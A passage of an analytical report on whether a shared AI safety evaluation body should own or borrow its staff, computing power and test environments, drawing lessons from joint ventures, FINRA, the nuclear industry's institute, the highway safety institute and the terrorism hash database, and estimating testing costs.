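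Price is the most obvious source of conflict. A parent that sells to its own venture gains from a high price as the seller and loses only part of that gain as an owner. If it owns half the venture and overcharges by $10 million, it bears $5 million of the venture's loss and its partner bears the rest. Ankura gives the example of Airbus, whose four owners did all the manufacturing when it was a joint venture. Each had an incentive to inflate its costs, and people called the annual pricing meeting "the liars' club". Nobody knew whether any particular airliner was sold at a profit.

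Donations can also lead to disputes over value. According to Ankura's *No Conflict, No Interest* (2022), parents often disagree about whether a cheap service is a contribution that should earn its provider a larger stake or just a discounted sale. Some services, such as a licence for technology that the parent sells to nobody else, also have no market price. Members of an evaluation body could disagree in the same way about computing credits. A cloud company might want to count them towards its dues at list price, while the other members would point out that spare capacity costs the company much less.

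Parent companies rarely seem to profiteer from the services they provide to a joint venture. Of the service agreements that Ankura examined, 47 percent charged the venture at cost, 31 percent charged a fixed fee, and only 3 percent used market prices. But providing a service may also give a parent data and market intelligence to use in its own business. For an evaluation body, this is probably a bigger concern than what the service costs, because a member that hosts the tests might learn what the evaluators are looking for.

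Borrowing from a parent becomes a problem when the parent wants the same resource for itself. Ankura's *Why Joint Ventures Fail, And How to Prevent It* (2016) describes an Asian beer venture in which a global brewer had bought a half share. The partners expected $200 million in added value, half of it from better sales and marketing. But the global brewer did not send its best people, and those it sent had no experience in Asia or emerging markets. The venture also struggled to reach the experts who had stayed at the parent, and it never gained the half that depended on their skills.

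An agreement can require a partner to supply engineers without ensuring that they are good. One Asian pharmaceutical company addressed this problem by listing more than two dozen skills that its American biotech partner had to teach it, with payments and penalties attached to each. An evaluation body that relies on members' staff could set similar conditions, such as requiring a member to provide a named engineer who can get a model running within two days. It would be harder to specify how willing that engineer must be to help find the model's faults.

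Quality is difficult to enforce partly because the contracts are vague. In 46 percent of the agreements, the only performance standard was boilerplate, such as a promise of appropriate care. Only 36 percent required regular performance reviews, and only 21 percent tied any incentive or penalty to the service. About a third gave the venture the right to inspect the provider's accounts. Another third did not say who owned intellectual property created during the work, which for an evaluation body could include testing software written by borrowed engineers.

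A venture's chief executive may hesitate to complain about a parent's bad service, even if the contract is clear, because the person responsible for it may sit on the venture's board. In 70 percent of ventures, approving, changing or ending a transaction with a parent in effect requires unanimous agreement, so a parent that provides a service can block attempts to end it. Half of the chief executives in Ankura's research would have ended such services if they had been free to.

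That figure needs some care, because chief executives may overrate what they could do alone, and the other half would keep the services. Ankura also reports on an American oil and gas venture that bought more than $100 million of services from one partner. An annual review compared the services' cost and quality with alternatives and found that the venture could save 25 percent by doing some of the work itself, hiring outsiders for some, and simplifying the rest. Parents often provide services designed for a much larger company, so a poor fit doesn't necessarily mean bad faith.

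The right to leave can also work against the venture. Nearly 40 percent of the agreements with termination clauses allowed either side to end the service without giving a reason. Such a clause helps a venture that is stuck with a bad supplier, but it would be dangerous for an evaluation body if it also let a member withdraw its machines shortly before a test. The body would want to be able to leave easily while requiring long notice from the member, and it would have to negotiate these unequal terms at the start.

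### Integrion and its 17 owners

Owning its assets doesn't help a joint venture much if every parent can add requirements for what those assets must do. Integrion was an electronic-banking venture whose owners included IBM and many large American banks. According to Ankura, it tried to meet the individual needs of 17 quarrelling owners, built a product that had many features but did nothing well, and collapsed.

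This brief account, from an article about preventing failure, gives only one cause. Weak demand or better rival products may also have contributed. The article includes a warning against blaming everything on the number of owners. Iridium, a satellite telephone venture with 19 partners, went bankrupt nine months after launch, and Ankura attributes this to heavy capital costs, faulty technology and poor commercial appeal.

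Still, a shared evaluation body could easily face the same pressure as Integrion. One member might want tests that satisfy European regulators, another a report to show its corporate customers, and a third an early warning of faults in its own product. Each request could be reasonable, but agreeing to all of them could leave the body no time to test for the dangerous abilities it was meant to examine.

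A healthcare software venture found a way to limit such requests. Each owner may pay for up to five developers to build features it wants for itself. The venture hires and manages these developers, and the owner is responsible for their programme of work. An evaluation body could similarly let members buy extra tests without changing the common ones. It would need to keep the people doing this work away from its findings about the member that paid for it, a complication the software venture did not have.

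Having several owners also slows change. In Ankura's benchmarking, 69 percent of partners disagreed on long-term strategy and 58 percent could not agree on the next annual budget. Some of the 150 ventures studied in another data set delayed necessary changes to their structure by up to 30 months. Four parents of one metals venture agreed that it should expand and improve its operations, then argued about the details for years and lost hundreds of millions of dollars in profit.

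If an evaluation body updated its tests every quarter, as Hassabis proposes, a 30-month delay would make it miss ten updates. Staff with authority over the body's own machines and test questions could avoid most of that delay, but the members would have to delegate that authority as well as hand over the assets.

Of the ventures that restructured, 79 percent were seen as successful, compared with 33 percent of those that stayed unchanged. Part of this gap may exist because parents who get on well find it easier both to agree on changes and to run a good business.

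### Why new ventures borrow anyway

Borrowing lets a venture start sooner and with less capital, because the parents already have buildings, accountants, machines and experienced staff. The venture can then concentrate on the work that only it can do. In an international venture, according to the IMF article, the local partner can contribute knowledge of the market and of government rules, and perhaps existing factories, while the foreign partner can contribute technology, management skill and access to export markets. A venture could spend years trying to build all this alone.

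Ankura thinks borrowing best suits ventures that develop new technology. These ventures' prospects are uncertain and their needs change quickly, so giving them a full organisation of their own could be an expensive mistake. Ankura advises independence for fifty-fifty ventures that combine two mature businesses, because these ventures are usually big enough to support themselves.

By this reasoning, a new evaluation body should borrow much of what it needs from its member firms. In its first year, it would not know how much computing its tests will need in the third, and machines bought too early could sit idle or become outdated. The member firms also have the rarest expertise.

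However, borrowing a parent's systems can be more expensive than it looks. One biofuel venture with only $10 million in backing had to follow every corporate process of its large global owner, like an internal division, which made its costs uncompetitive. An evaluation body's costs could rise in a similar way if each member required its own security procedure for every person and file.

Joint ventures without a majority owner tend to rely less on their owners' services as they get older. In Ankura's data on 244 ventures, 42 percent of those at least five years old operated as independent companies with limited ties to their owners.

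Success may lead to independence, so a link between the two does not show that independence makes ventures successful. Ankura itself describes ventures as seeking more independence once they have grown and proved themselves, and parents have little reason to interfere with a business that is doing well. The older group also excludes ventures that failed in their first five years. Any comparison like Killing's has the same problem, because parents may have left alone the ventures that were already doing well.

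A shared evaluation body could borrow assets at first and buy its own later, as many joint ventures do, but early dependence might do it more lasting harm. A business that overpays its parent for two years can recover the money later, whereas an evaluation body that publishes a doubtful report on a member's model in its first year may never regain the trust it loses. So it has more reason to own the sensitive assets from the start and borrow the rest, with a date and a budget for replacing them written into the founding agreement. Without that date and budget, it may end up like the ventures whose chief executives want to drop a parent's services but can't.

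### A body that judges its own parents

Researchers usually measure a joint venture's success by its survival, its profits or its managers' opinion of it. An evaluation body could do well on all three and still be useless, because its members would have good reason to keep funding it and rate it highly if it ran cheap tests and never found anything embarrassing. Ankura counts a venture as a failure when it falls short of its shareholders' strategic, financial or operational expectations, and at least half fail by this standard. The standard suits an evaluation body poorly, because a good one should sometimes disappoint the companies that pay for it.

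If Starbucks supplies poor coffee beans to its joint venture with PepsiCo, both companies lose money, but a member of an evaluation body may benefit from a weak test of its own model. Customers also notice bad coffee within days, while a weak safety test can look the same as a strong one until something goes wrong.

Hardly any of the ventures in these studies had to judge their parents, so the percentages are a poor basis for predicting how an evaluation body would perform. The higher returns on shared assets are very weak evidence of whether its findings would be honest. The conflicts over services are more relevant, because they come from a parent being both an owner and a supplier, as a member of an evaluation body would be. These conflicts arose even where the parents wanted the venture to succeed, so they would probably be worse where a parent feared the result.

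The danger also depends on which service a member provides. A member could run an evaluation body's payroll badly without affecting its scores, but badly run test machines or badly kept logs would affect them.

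## What do industry-run oversight bodies in other fields own?

Few joint ventures have to judge their parent companies, but some industry bodies exist mainly to judge their members. In the United States, FINRA supervises stockbrokers and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations reviews reactors, and both get their funding from the firms they judge. Insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism doesn't review its members, but its history shows what happens when one member hosts a shared database.

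### FINRA's staff, money and machines

A brokerage firm that deals with the American public generally has to join FINRA, so FINRA's members are the firms it examines. According to FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026), it has about 3,200 member firms, with 630,000 registered staff. In 2025 FINRA conducted 970 routine examinations, which it allocates by risk, and worked on more than 6,500 examinations or investigations with a specific cause.

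FINRA's main asset is its workforce. FINRA had about 3,700 employees at the end of 2025, about 500 fewer than a year earlier, and pay and benefits made up two-thirds of its $1.7 billion in expenses. People from member firms serve on the board and on committees, and some help decide disciplinary cases. But the examiners are FINRA employees, so member firms can't recall them.

FINRA rents much of its computing power. It spent $216 million on cloud computing and software in 2025, while its internally developed software had a book value of only $47 million. Renting is less risky for FINRA than it would be for an AI evaluation body that rented computing power from Google, because FINRA examines brokers and a cloud company has little reason to care what the examiners find.

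FINRA also has $2.3 billion in reserves, mostly from selling its stake in the Nasdaq stock exchange between 2000 and 2006. Its policy is to keep at least a year's spending in reserve, and it could currently operate for more than a year without collecting any fees. An AI body could adopt the same policy, but it would have no such stake to sell, so its members would have to fund the reserve at the start.

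The members still have some influence over the money. Their representatives sit on the board, which approves the budget and in 2025 gave members $150 million in rebates because busy markets had brought in more fees than expected. FINRA keeps fines out of its operating budget and doesn't consider them when it sets pay, so an examiner gains nothing by finding a violation. It spends the fines on projects that the board or its finance committee approves. In 2025, this spending included $27.7 million for better examination, investigation and disciplinary tools, according to FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*.

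These assets would be of little use if brokers could refuse to cooperate. FINRA doesn't need to own its members' records because its rules require them to hand over records and answer questions. A broker who refuses can lose the right to work in the industry.

### The audit trail that 28 organisations own together

FINRA used to keep its own record of stock orders, the Order Audit Trail System. It covered orders from FINRA's members but not trading on the exchanges, so FINRA had to get the exchanges' data through separate agreements and combine it with its own. After the "flash crash" of May 2010, when share prices suddenly collapsed and recovered, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that the existing records were not good enough to reconstruct the day's trading.

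In 2012 the SEC required FINRA and the exchanges to build a single record of all orders, the Consolidated Audit Trail. They own it through a company, CAT LLC, which owns the data. Each of the company's 28 owners has an equal interest and one vote, according to its *Financial Statements* (2026).

FINRA, one of the owners, operates the system under contract through a subsidiary, which charged $184 million in 2024, about 86 percent of CAT LLC's operating expenses. It replaced Thesys, a contractor the owners had removed. Markets Media's *FINRA Tapped as CAT Plan Processor* (2019) reported that FINRA stayed out of the vote that gave it the job. According to WatersTechnology's *CAT Rollout Moves Forward Following Processor Change*, FINRA then created a separate company to do the work because FINRA would itself report data to the system and receive data from it.

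FINRA has little power as an owner. In a letter to the SEC, FINRA (2026) complained that it has one vote in 28, although it oversees the brokers behind off-exchange trades, which make up more than 40 percent of US share trading. Important decisions need 19 votes, so any ten votes can block them. Four groups of exchanges hold 21 votes between them and, according to FINRA, vote in the interest of their parent companies. Cboe and Nasdaq have six votes each, so either can block an important decision with the help of one other group.

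The economic case for majority voting over unanimity assumed that each owner has one vote. Here, however, a company can gain votes by registering more exchanges. An AI evaluation body would have the same problem if, for example, a member's subsidiaries could join separately.

FINRA calls the arrangement inefficient and conflicted, and says it opposed the design before the SEC adopted it. It wants the SEC to take over governance and funding. CAT LLC (2026) replied in its own letter that the SEC "cannot simply assume ownership" because the owners have property and contractual rights. The company says it would consider a transfer on suitable terms, including fair treatment of the $915 million its owners lent it without interest, most of which it has not repaid.

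The two letters also disagree about why the project has been so troubled. FINRA mainly blames joint decision-making, though it admits that many of the costs come from the SEC's own design choices. CAT LLC emphasises the SEC's changing demands, which some owners fought in court, and the SEC's underestimate of the data volume. The SEC expected 58 billion records a day, but the average in early 2026 was 788 billion. After the SEC approved changes to save money, the annual budget fell from $249 million to $147 million, which suggests that CAT LLC is at least partly right.

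Funding is still unsettled eleven years after the owners' first proposal. In 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the formula for dividing costs between the owners and the brokers, and the replacement runs only until March 2028. If the replacement also fails, no owner has to lend more. Regulators have no older system to return to because it closed in 2021.

Even so, the shared system lets regulators follow an order from one market to another, which FINRA's own system could not do. The SEC credits it with helping to uncover a fraud that made at least $47 million. FINRA could not realistically have been the sole owner, because no single organisation had the authority to collect all the data. An AI body might likewise find that only a shared database can hold incident reports from every developer, but it should agree on the funding and voting rules before anyone depends on the database.

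### Is FINRA too lenient?

*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) lists several critics who say FINRA goes easy on the firms that fund it. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring brokerages over investors, and whistleblowers have said it does little about problem brokers at the largest firms. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, thinks its fines are so low that some large firms would rather pay an occasional fine than pay to follow the rules.

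A rule for high-risk firms has become a test of this criticism. It lets FINRA label a firm "restricted" if it has far more complaints and disciplinary events than others of its size. FINRA can then make the firm keep cash in an account it can't freely use. In the rule's first year, FINRA applied the label to no firms, while the consultancy SLCG found at least 13 that seemed to deserve it. SLCG advises lawyers in securities cases, so it isn't neutral either.

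The absence of labels is hard to interpret. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 21-34* describes an annual process with several steps, and a firm that FINRA flags early can still avoid the label. Some firms may have fixed their problems in time, which would mean the threat of the label worked, but others may have found a loophole.

It is also unclear how far the rule reaches the biggest firms. Financial Planning's *In FINRA’s new crosshairs?* concluded from FINRA's own analysis that only small and medium-sized brokerages would be at risk. But Rozen's *Despite Rule Change, Finra's BrokerCheck Tags No Restricted Firms* reports that FINRA's 2019 proposal had counted five large firms with at least 750 recorded events in five years. The accounts may differ because a firm can be large by FINRA's definition and still be much smaller than Merrill Lynch.

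In 2025, FINRA barred 187 people from the industry and suspended 235, but expelled only one firm and suspended four. It imposed $77.6 million in fines, about half of what it rebated to members. Nobody can say whether this is lenient without knowing how much misconduct there was.

Some members of Congress have the opposite complaint. At a hearing in March 2026, Representative Lisa McClain objected that FINRA's staff write binding rules and can end a person's career, even though FINRA is exempt from the transparency laws that apply to federal agencies. InvestmentNews' *FINRA remains under pressure* (2026) also quotes Sander Ressler, a compliance consultant, who thinks it is legitimate to worry that FINRA might be gentler with the large firms that contribute the most money.

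FINRA says it protects investors at no cost to taxpayers. In written testimony defending self-regulation, law professor Onnig Dombalagian argued that the industry knows its own markets and has a reputation to protect. He also pointed to the surveillance systems that bodies like FINRA maintain. These are reasonable arguments for having FINRA, but they don't show that it treats large members as strictly as small ones.

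The SEC, a government regulator, is supposed to check this. It opened 21 inspections of FINRA's programmes, including its handling of conflicts of interest, between fiscal years 2021 and 2023, according to *Securities Regulation* (2024) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. GAO reported that FINRA had agreed to fix enough of the serious problems to meet the SEC's target, but the SEC considered the findings too sensitive to publish. Financial Planning's *SEC blocks details of FINRA exams, again* observed that GAO's reviews may be the only regular independent look at the SEC's supervision of FINRA.

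### Borrowed inspectors in the nuclear industry

American electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, a few months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because an accident at one plant could turn the public against every plant.

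The institute has permanent staff, its own standards for judging a plant, and records of equipment failures and near misses from across the industry. It doesn't own a reactor for testing. About every two years it sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team includes permanent staff, people on loan from member companies, and people from other plants who join for that one visit. They also watch the plant's operators handle simulated emergencies on the plant's own simulator.

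The institute thus borrows inspectors from the industry and a test environment from the plant under review. This works better than one might expect, because a visiting engineer judges another company's plant and has little reason to flatter it, since a serious accident there would hurt his own employer too. He can also take home any good ideas he finds.

An AI body would find this harder to copy. When the institute began, most electricity companies had a monopoly in their own area, so they lost little by letting another company's engineer look around. AI developers compete for the same customers, and an engineer on loan from one could learn a great deal from two weeks inside another.

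Each plant receives a rating from 1, the best, to 5. The institute doesn't publish the ratings, but it tells the plant's chief executive and, at a private meeting, the heads of the other companies. A bad rating is embarrassing and can also raise the plant's insurance premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, takes the ratings into account when it sets them.

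The institute defends this secrecy by arguing that people speak more openly when their words will not appear in a newspaper. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, can see much of the institute's work. In 1992, a federal appeals court ruled that the commission could withhold some of the institute's reports from a campaign group that had requested them, because the institute had supplied them voluntarily and normally kept such material confidential.

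Outsiders therefore have to judge the institute mostly by how the plants perform. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer after the early 1980s, and reactors now produce power for far more of the year. The institute probably deserves some of the credit, but the federal regulator also became stricter after Three Mile Island, and several poorly performing plants closed.

The institute privately criticised Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, for years without getting enough improvement. In 1987 the regulator discovered that control-room operators were sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. The institute's president then sent the company a scathing letter, and its two top executives soon left. Private pressure seems to have worked much better once the government had closed the plant.

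Neither industry-run nor government oversight reliably catches serious safety problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. Both the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had visited the plant for years without catching the corrosion.

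After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission recommended in 2011 that the oil industry create a similar safety institute of its own. It warned against giving the job to the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby group, because a lobby group would find it hard to demand costly changes from its members. The industry still put its new Center for Offshore Safety inside the American Petroleum Institute.

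### A crash laboratory that carmakers don't pay for

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety rates cars, but its members are car insurers and their trade associations. Insurers pay when people get hurt, so they have a financial reason to want safer cars and none to go easy on a particular manufacturer. They also have interests other than safety. The institute's old low-speed bumper tests measured repair bills, which affect how much insurers pay more than whether people survive crashes.

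The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has had its own crash laboratory in Virginia since 1992, where it designs tests, runs them and keeps the results. It normally buys its cars from dealers so that manufacturers can't prepare special ones. Its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, relies on insurers' claims data, which show how cars do on real roads.

Carmakers play a small part in the process. For some ratings, the institute accepts a manufacturer's own test data and repeats some of the tests to check them. In its early side-impact programme, it tested cars without optional side airbags, but ran a second test with them if the manufacturer asked and paid for the extra car. In both cases, the institute decides what counts as a pass.

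Because the institute has its own laboratory, it can change its tests when carmakers have learned to pass them. In 2012 it introduced a test in which only the outer edge of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a barrier. Only two of the first eleven cars received the top rating, and manufacturers began to strengthen their designs. Four years later the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had all done well on the driver's side, and only one did well again. Some manufacturers had improved the tested side and neglected the other, so in 2017 the institute began rating the passenger's side too.

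An AI developer that tunes a model to known test questions does much the same thing. The institute caught the problem because it could buy seven cars and crash them without asking permission from anyone, including its members.

The institute has no legal power over carmakers and depends on publicity. Manufacturers advertise good ratings, and poor ratings make the news. The institute estimates that a driver in a car rated good in its original frontal test is 46 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash than a driver in one rated poor. This estimate of its own usefulness deserves some caution, but road deaths at least provide a check that doesn't depend on the laboratory.

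### The terrorism database on Facebook's platform

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database for identifying terrorist images and videos in December 2016, when European governments were pressing them to remove such material faster. The following year they founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. The database holds hashes, which are digital fingerprints calculated from files. If one company adds the hash of an execution video, the others can recognise copies without receiving the video.

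At first the forum was not a separate legal entity, and its members used the database through ThreatExchange, Facebook's data-sharing platform. Facebook was therefore a member, a contributor and the host. This arrangement was quick and cheap because Facebook had already built the platform. In 2019 Facebook also released its hashing software publicly, so the other members relied on it less for hashing.

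In March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the first attack live on Facebook. Governments demanded more from the companies, which announced in September that the forum would become an independent organisation. It got its own staff, an advisory committee that includes governments and outside experts, and, in 2020, its first executive director, Nicholas Rasmussen, who had run the US National Counterterrorism Center.

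The founding companies kept control of the operating board and continued to provide most of the money, and the database remained on Facebook's platform at first. Members still choose which hashes to add, and each decides for itself what to do when it finds a match.

The database would have been almost as hard to check on the forum's own servers, because the original images and videos stay with the companies and nobody can reconstruct a video from its hash. Even if the forum owned every entry, it could not tell whether a particular hash came from a terrorist video or from a news report about one. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek made a related criticism in *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020), arguing that such cooperation can spread one company's mistakes to the others while outsiders have no way to see them. An AI evaluation body that owned a table of scores but not the logs behind them would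 have the same weakness.

### Does ownership explain their independence?

| Body | Whom it judges | What it owns or controls | What it borrows or rents | Why firms cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Its members | Examiners, reserves, software | Cloud computing | Legal duty, with SEC supervision |
| Nuclear institute | Its members | Permanent staff, standards, failure records | Inspectors, plant simulators | Federal regulator, insurer, other members |
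| Highway safety institute | Carmakers, which are not members | Crash laboratory, test methods | Insurers' claims data, some carmakers' test data | Publicity; it can buy the cars anyway |
| Counter-terrorism forum | Nobody | Staff and rules, since becoming separate | Hashes and, at first, Facebook's platform | Pressure from governments |

Owning assets is not enough to make an oversight body independent. FINRA has thousands of employees and more than a year's spending in reserve, yet people still suspect it of favouring its members, because those members pay its fees and sit on its board. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations owns less and borrows inspectors, but it can be harsh with its members in private because they have more to fear from each other's failures and it is backed by a regulator that can shut them down.

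Who an oversight body's members are appears to matter more than whether it owns its laboratory. The highway safety institute seems the most independent of the four from the companies it judges, and it owns the most impressive laboratory, but its members would have the same reason to want honest results if it rented one. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars in Europe, has a good reputation even though outside laboratories do its crash tests. Its members include governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups.

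Four bodies are too few to prove this, especially since they differ in almost every other way. All four have also survived, so the sample may leave out industry bodies that failed for lack of equipment.

Ownership does seem to explain, more narrowly, how freely a body can choose what to examine. The passenger-side crash test is the best example, because the institute owned the laboratory, the method and the cars, and so could follow up a suspicion at once. This supports the economic argument for giving an evaluator its own tests.

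The planned Standards Authority would resemble FINRA in its membership but lack FINRA's legal powers and government supervisor. It would also lack the link to insurance that makes a poor rating expensive for a nuclear plant operator. One AI developer's safety failure may harm the others to some extent, but developers also gain customers when a rival stumbles, so members have a mixed interest in each other's safety.

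Carmakers sell to anyone, so the highway safety institute can buy cars to test without their permission. Even with the same membership and laboratory, an AI evaluation body couldn't buy a model before its release, when a test could still prevent harm. After release, it could test the model through an ordinary customer account, but the model would still run on the developer's computers, and the developer could see the questions arrive.

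## Should the body own its computing power and test environment?

A test of an AI agent normally runs on two sets of machines. One runs the model and needs expensive processors designed for AI. The other runs the testing software and the environment, which might be a simulated company network or a folder of files for the agent to work on. Cheap, ordinary servers can do most of this second job.

If a member gives the body only black-box access, the model runs on the member's machines or on a cloud the member pays for. Buying a cluster of processors wouldn't change this, because the body would have no copy of the model to run on it. But the body could use its own servers to keep the test environment, scoring and logs out of the member's reach, and its own AI processors to run open models by itself.

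### What the host can see and stop

The body could use its own cluster, a rented cloud, public computers or its members' machines.

| Arrangement | What the host can see | What the host can limit or stop | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own cluster | The body is the host, so no outsider sees the environment or the logs | Only the body decides, apart from power and network suppliers | Members, mostly at the start |
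| Rented cloud | Number of machines, hours and network traffic, and the contents unless the body protects them | Capacity in a shortage, or the whole account | The body, by the hour |
| Public computers | Much the same, plus the purpose stated in the application | Place in the queue, total hours, permitted uses | Taxpayers |
| Members' machines | Potentially everything, including prompts, logs and scoring | Anything that no contract protects | The member |

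In all four arrangements, a developer that runs the model on its own machines can also see the prompts and when they arrive. Timing alone can reveal the evaluators' concerns. For example, if they send 50 versions of one question on the last night of a test, the developer can guess what worried them.

A contract can reduce this exposure. Some developers offer zero data retention, which means they promise not to store a customer's prompts or the model's answers. The evaluator usually can't verify that promise, and the developer can still slow the test down.

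Slowdowns are hard to interpret. METR (2026) reported that its staff had grown used to rate-limit errors when running large evaluations of unreleased models. These errors normally mean that a request was refused because too many had arrived, but many of them were spurious. METR doesn't suggest that any developer has deliberately delayed a test, but a developer could probably do so without attracting much attention.

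A cloud company has less interest in the result but may still suspend the body's account. Cloud providers generally reserve the right to suspend customers who seem to be attacking other computers, and a test of a model's hacking ability can look very much like an attack. The body would need written permission for such tests and a named contact at the provider who can restore the account at night.

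Operators of public computers have no commercial motive, but they have other users to serve. The operator of a national supercomputer typically puts jobs in a queue and gives each project a fixed number of hours, which suits a university group with a year to finish its work better than an evaluator with 30 days before a release. The operator may also forbid some dangerous tests. A private body funded by three of the world's richest companies would also have a weak claim on machines that taxpayers bought for scientists.

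Using members' machines is the quickest option and has technical advantages. The model already works there, the developer's engineers are nearby, and no copy of the weights has to leave the building. But the member could watch the evaluators develop a new test, which matters a great deal if the test is secret and little in early trials of a test that the body will publish anyway.

### Cloud companies with a stake in the result

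Renting is often the obvious compromise, but a body that rented from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, the largest cloud companies, would be paying a company that gains when at least one member's model does well. Google would itself be a member of the planned Standards Authority. Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic.

A cloud company is more likely to favour a larger customer during a shortage than to tamper with a test. In a shortage, it has to choose between the body and a much larger customer that is also the company under test. Tampering is less likely because its cloud business depends on customers trusting it with their secrets, and a scandal could hurt it far more than a delayed model would.

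Encryption helps protect data stored on rented systems. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that METR keeps certain sensitive materials in Google's office software but encrypts them so that only approved METR devices can read them. Google is one of the developers METR has worked with on risk assessments, so this is an example of an evaluator renting from a company it assesses.

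A running test is harder to protect, because a computer normally has to decrypt data before working on it. Some processors have a secure enclave, a protected area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The owner would still know when the body was running a test and roughly how large the test was, and could switch the machine off.

A cheaper precaution is to use two cloud companies and avoid testing a model on a cloud whose owner has a large stake in the model's developer. The body would then need to be able to move its test environment between the two clouds within days. Open-source software makes this easier. For example, METR's evaluation platform, Hawk, is open source and builds on Inspect, a free testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

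### What a round of testing costs

Developers charge for model use by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. Suppose the body has 1,000 tasks and runs each one 10 times, and the model generates 2 million tokens per run. At an illustrative price of $20 per million tokens, the evaluation would use 20 billion tokens and cost $400,000.

The repetition is necessary because a model may succeed at a task once and fail the next time. If its true success rate on a task is 50 percent, ten runs give an estimate with a standard error of about 16 percentage points. The average score over 1,000 tasks is much more precise, but an evaluator concerned with one dangerous task may want 40 runs of it to halve the error. Running every task 40 times would cost $1.6 million.

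These figures leave out input, the text that the model reads. An agent rereads much of its earlier work at every step, so input can cost more than output even though each input token is cheaper. If each run had 1,000 steps and the agent read 100,000 tokens per step, it would read 100 million tokens. At a discounted price of 50 cents per million for text it has already seen, this adds $50 to a run whose output costs $40, bringing the cost of the campaign to $900,000.

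If each of the Authority's three founders released two major models a year, six campaigns would cost $2.4 million without input and $5.4 million with it. That is a lot for a charity. The American government's testing centre could pay for 25 of the cheaper campaigns a year if it spent its entire $10 million annual budget on them. But the amount is small enough for the founders, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, to pay in cash through their dues. Cost alone is therefore a poor reason to make the body rely on free credits.

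If the body pays for tokens, its founding contract should say how to set a price for an unreleased model, which may have no list price, perhaps by using the developer's price for its previous model. Paying a member with money that came from the members is partly circular, but the body can move that money to another member's model or to its own machines, which it can't do with credits.

### When buying is cheaper than renting

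The token calculation covers models that stay with their developers. For open models, or for any weights that a member lets the body hold, the body needs processors and can choose between buying and renting them. The break-even use is the share of the year for which an owned processor must be busy to cost no more than a rented one:

*break-even use = yearly cost of owning ÷ (8,760 × hourly rent)*

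The yearly cost of owning a processor should include a share of the purchase price as well as electricity, space, repairs and technicians. Suppose, for illustration, that this comes to $12,000 and that the same processor rents for $3 an hour. Owning then costs the same as renting for 4,000 hours, so it is cheaper only if the processor is busy for more than about 46 percent of the 8,760 hours in a year. That threshold rises to 68 percent if the rent is $2 an hour and falls to 27 percent if it is $5.

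A body that buys its computing power bears the risk that rents will fall after it has paid. Newer processors can make an old cluster uncompetitive before it wears out, and a large new model may not fit on it. Google runs its Gemini models on chips of its own design, so a cluster of Nvidia processors might not run them without a lot of extra engineering, even if Google handed over the weights.

An evaluation body would also struggle to keep its machines busy, because developers want tests done just before a release. Suppose the body tests six models a year for 30 days each and needs its whole cluster for each test. If the tests never overlap, the cluster is busy 180 days a year, or 49 percent of the time, and buying is slightly cheaper than renting at $3 an hour. But rivals often release models within weeks of each other. If the six tests come in three overlapping pairs, the body needs twice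 as many processors, and they are busy only 90 days a year, or 25 percent of the time. Each hour of use then costs $5.56.

The body could use its machines in quiet months to develop tests, examine open models and repeat old experiments. This makes ownership more attractive if that work is worth doing, but running machines only to raise utilisation saves no money.

Owning some machines and renting others can be cheaper than only owning or only renting, for example if the body needs 20 processors all year and another 80 for 90 days.

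| Arrangement | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Own all 100 | $1,200,000 |
| Rent whatever it needs | $1,044,000 |
| Own 20 and rent 80 for 90 days | $758,400 |

The mixture costs 27 percent less than renting everything. Its weak point is the 90 days, because processors may be scarce when several developers are preparing releases. Reserving processors solves this, but the body then pays for hours it may not use, so the saving would probably be less than 27 percent.

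### Free tokens and METR's policy on payment

AI companies often support evaluators with tokens or computing time instead of money. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses what it calls "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as partners that have provided access and tokens. METR's *Featured Research* also names xAI as a partner and states that METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments.

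METR's policy on donations has become stricter. In an older post, *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes, who leads METR, wrote that it was open to donations from individual employees of AI laboratories, though not from senior decision-makers, and only if they made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses donations from anyone who works at a frontier AI company, but it still receives free tokens. Barnes listed free model access among METR's conflicting incentives, and noted that several laboratories provided it for research even when METR wasn't evaluating one of their models.

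Free tokens for a specific evaluation probably add little to an evaluator's dependence on the developer, because a developer that wanted to stop the test could withdraw the model even if METR were paying to use it. Free tokens for general research and engineering add more, because they reduce METR's everyday costs. If a developer stopped providing them after a harsh report, METR would have to find the money elsewhere or do less work. The same would be true if the developer withdrew a cash grant.

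In March 2026, attackers stole a key to METR's account for publicly available models and used it for three weeks. The credits they consumed would have cost about $600,000, one and a half times the output bill for the campaign above. METR was slow to notice, partly because it was not paying for the credits. A finance officer would presumably have questioned a bill of that size. There was also no natural ceiling on spending, and the key offered no way to set a limit.

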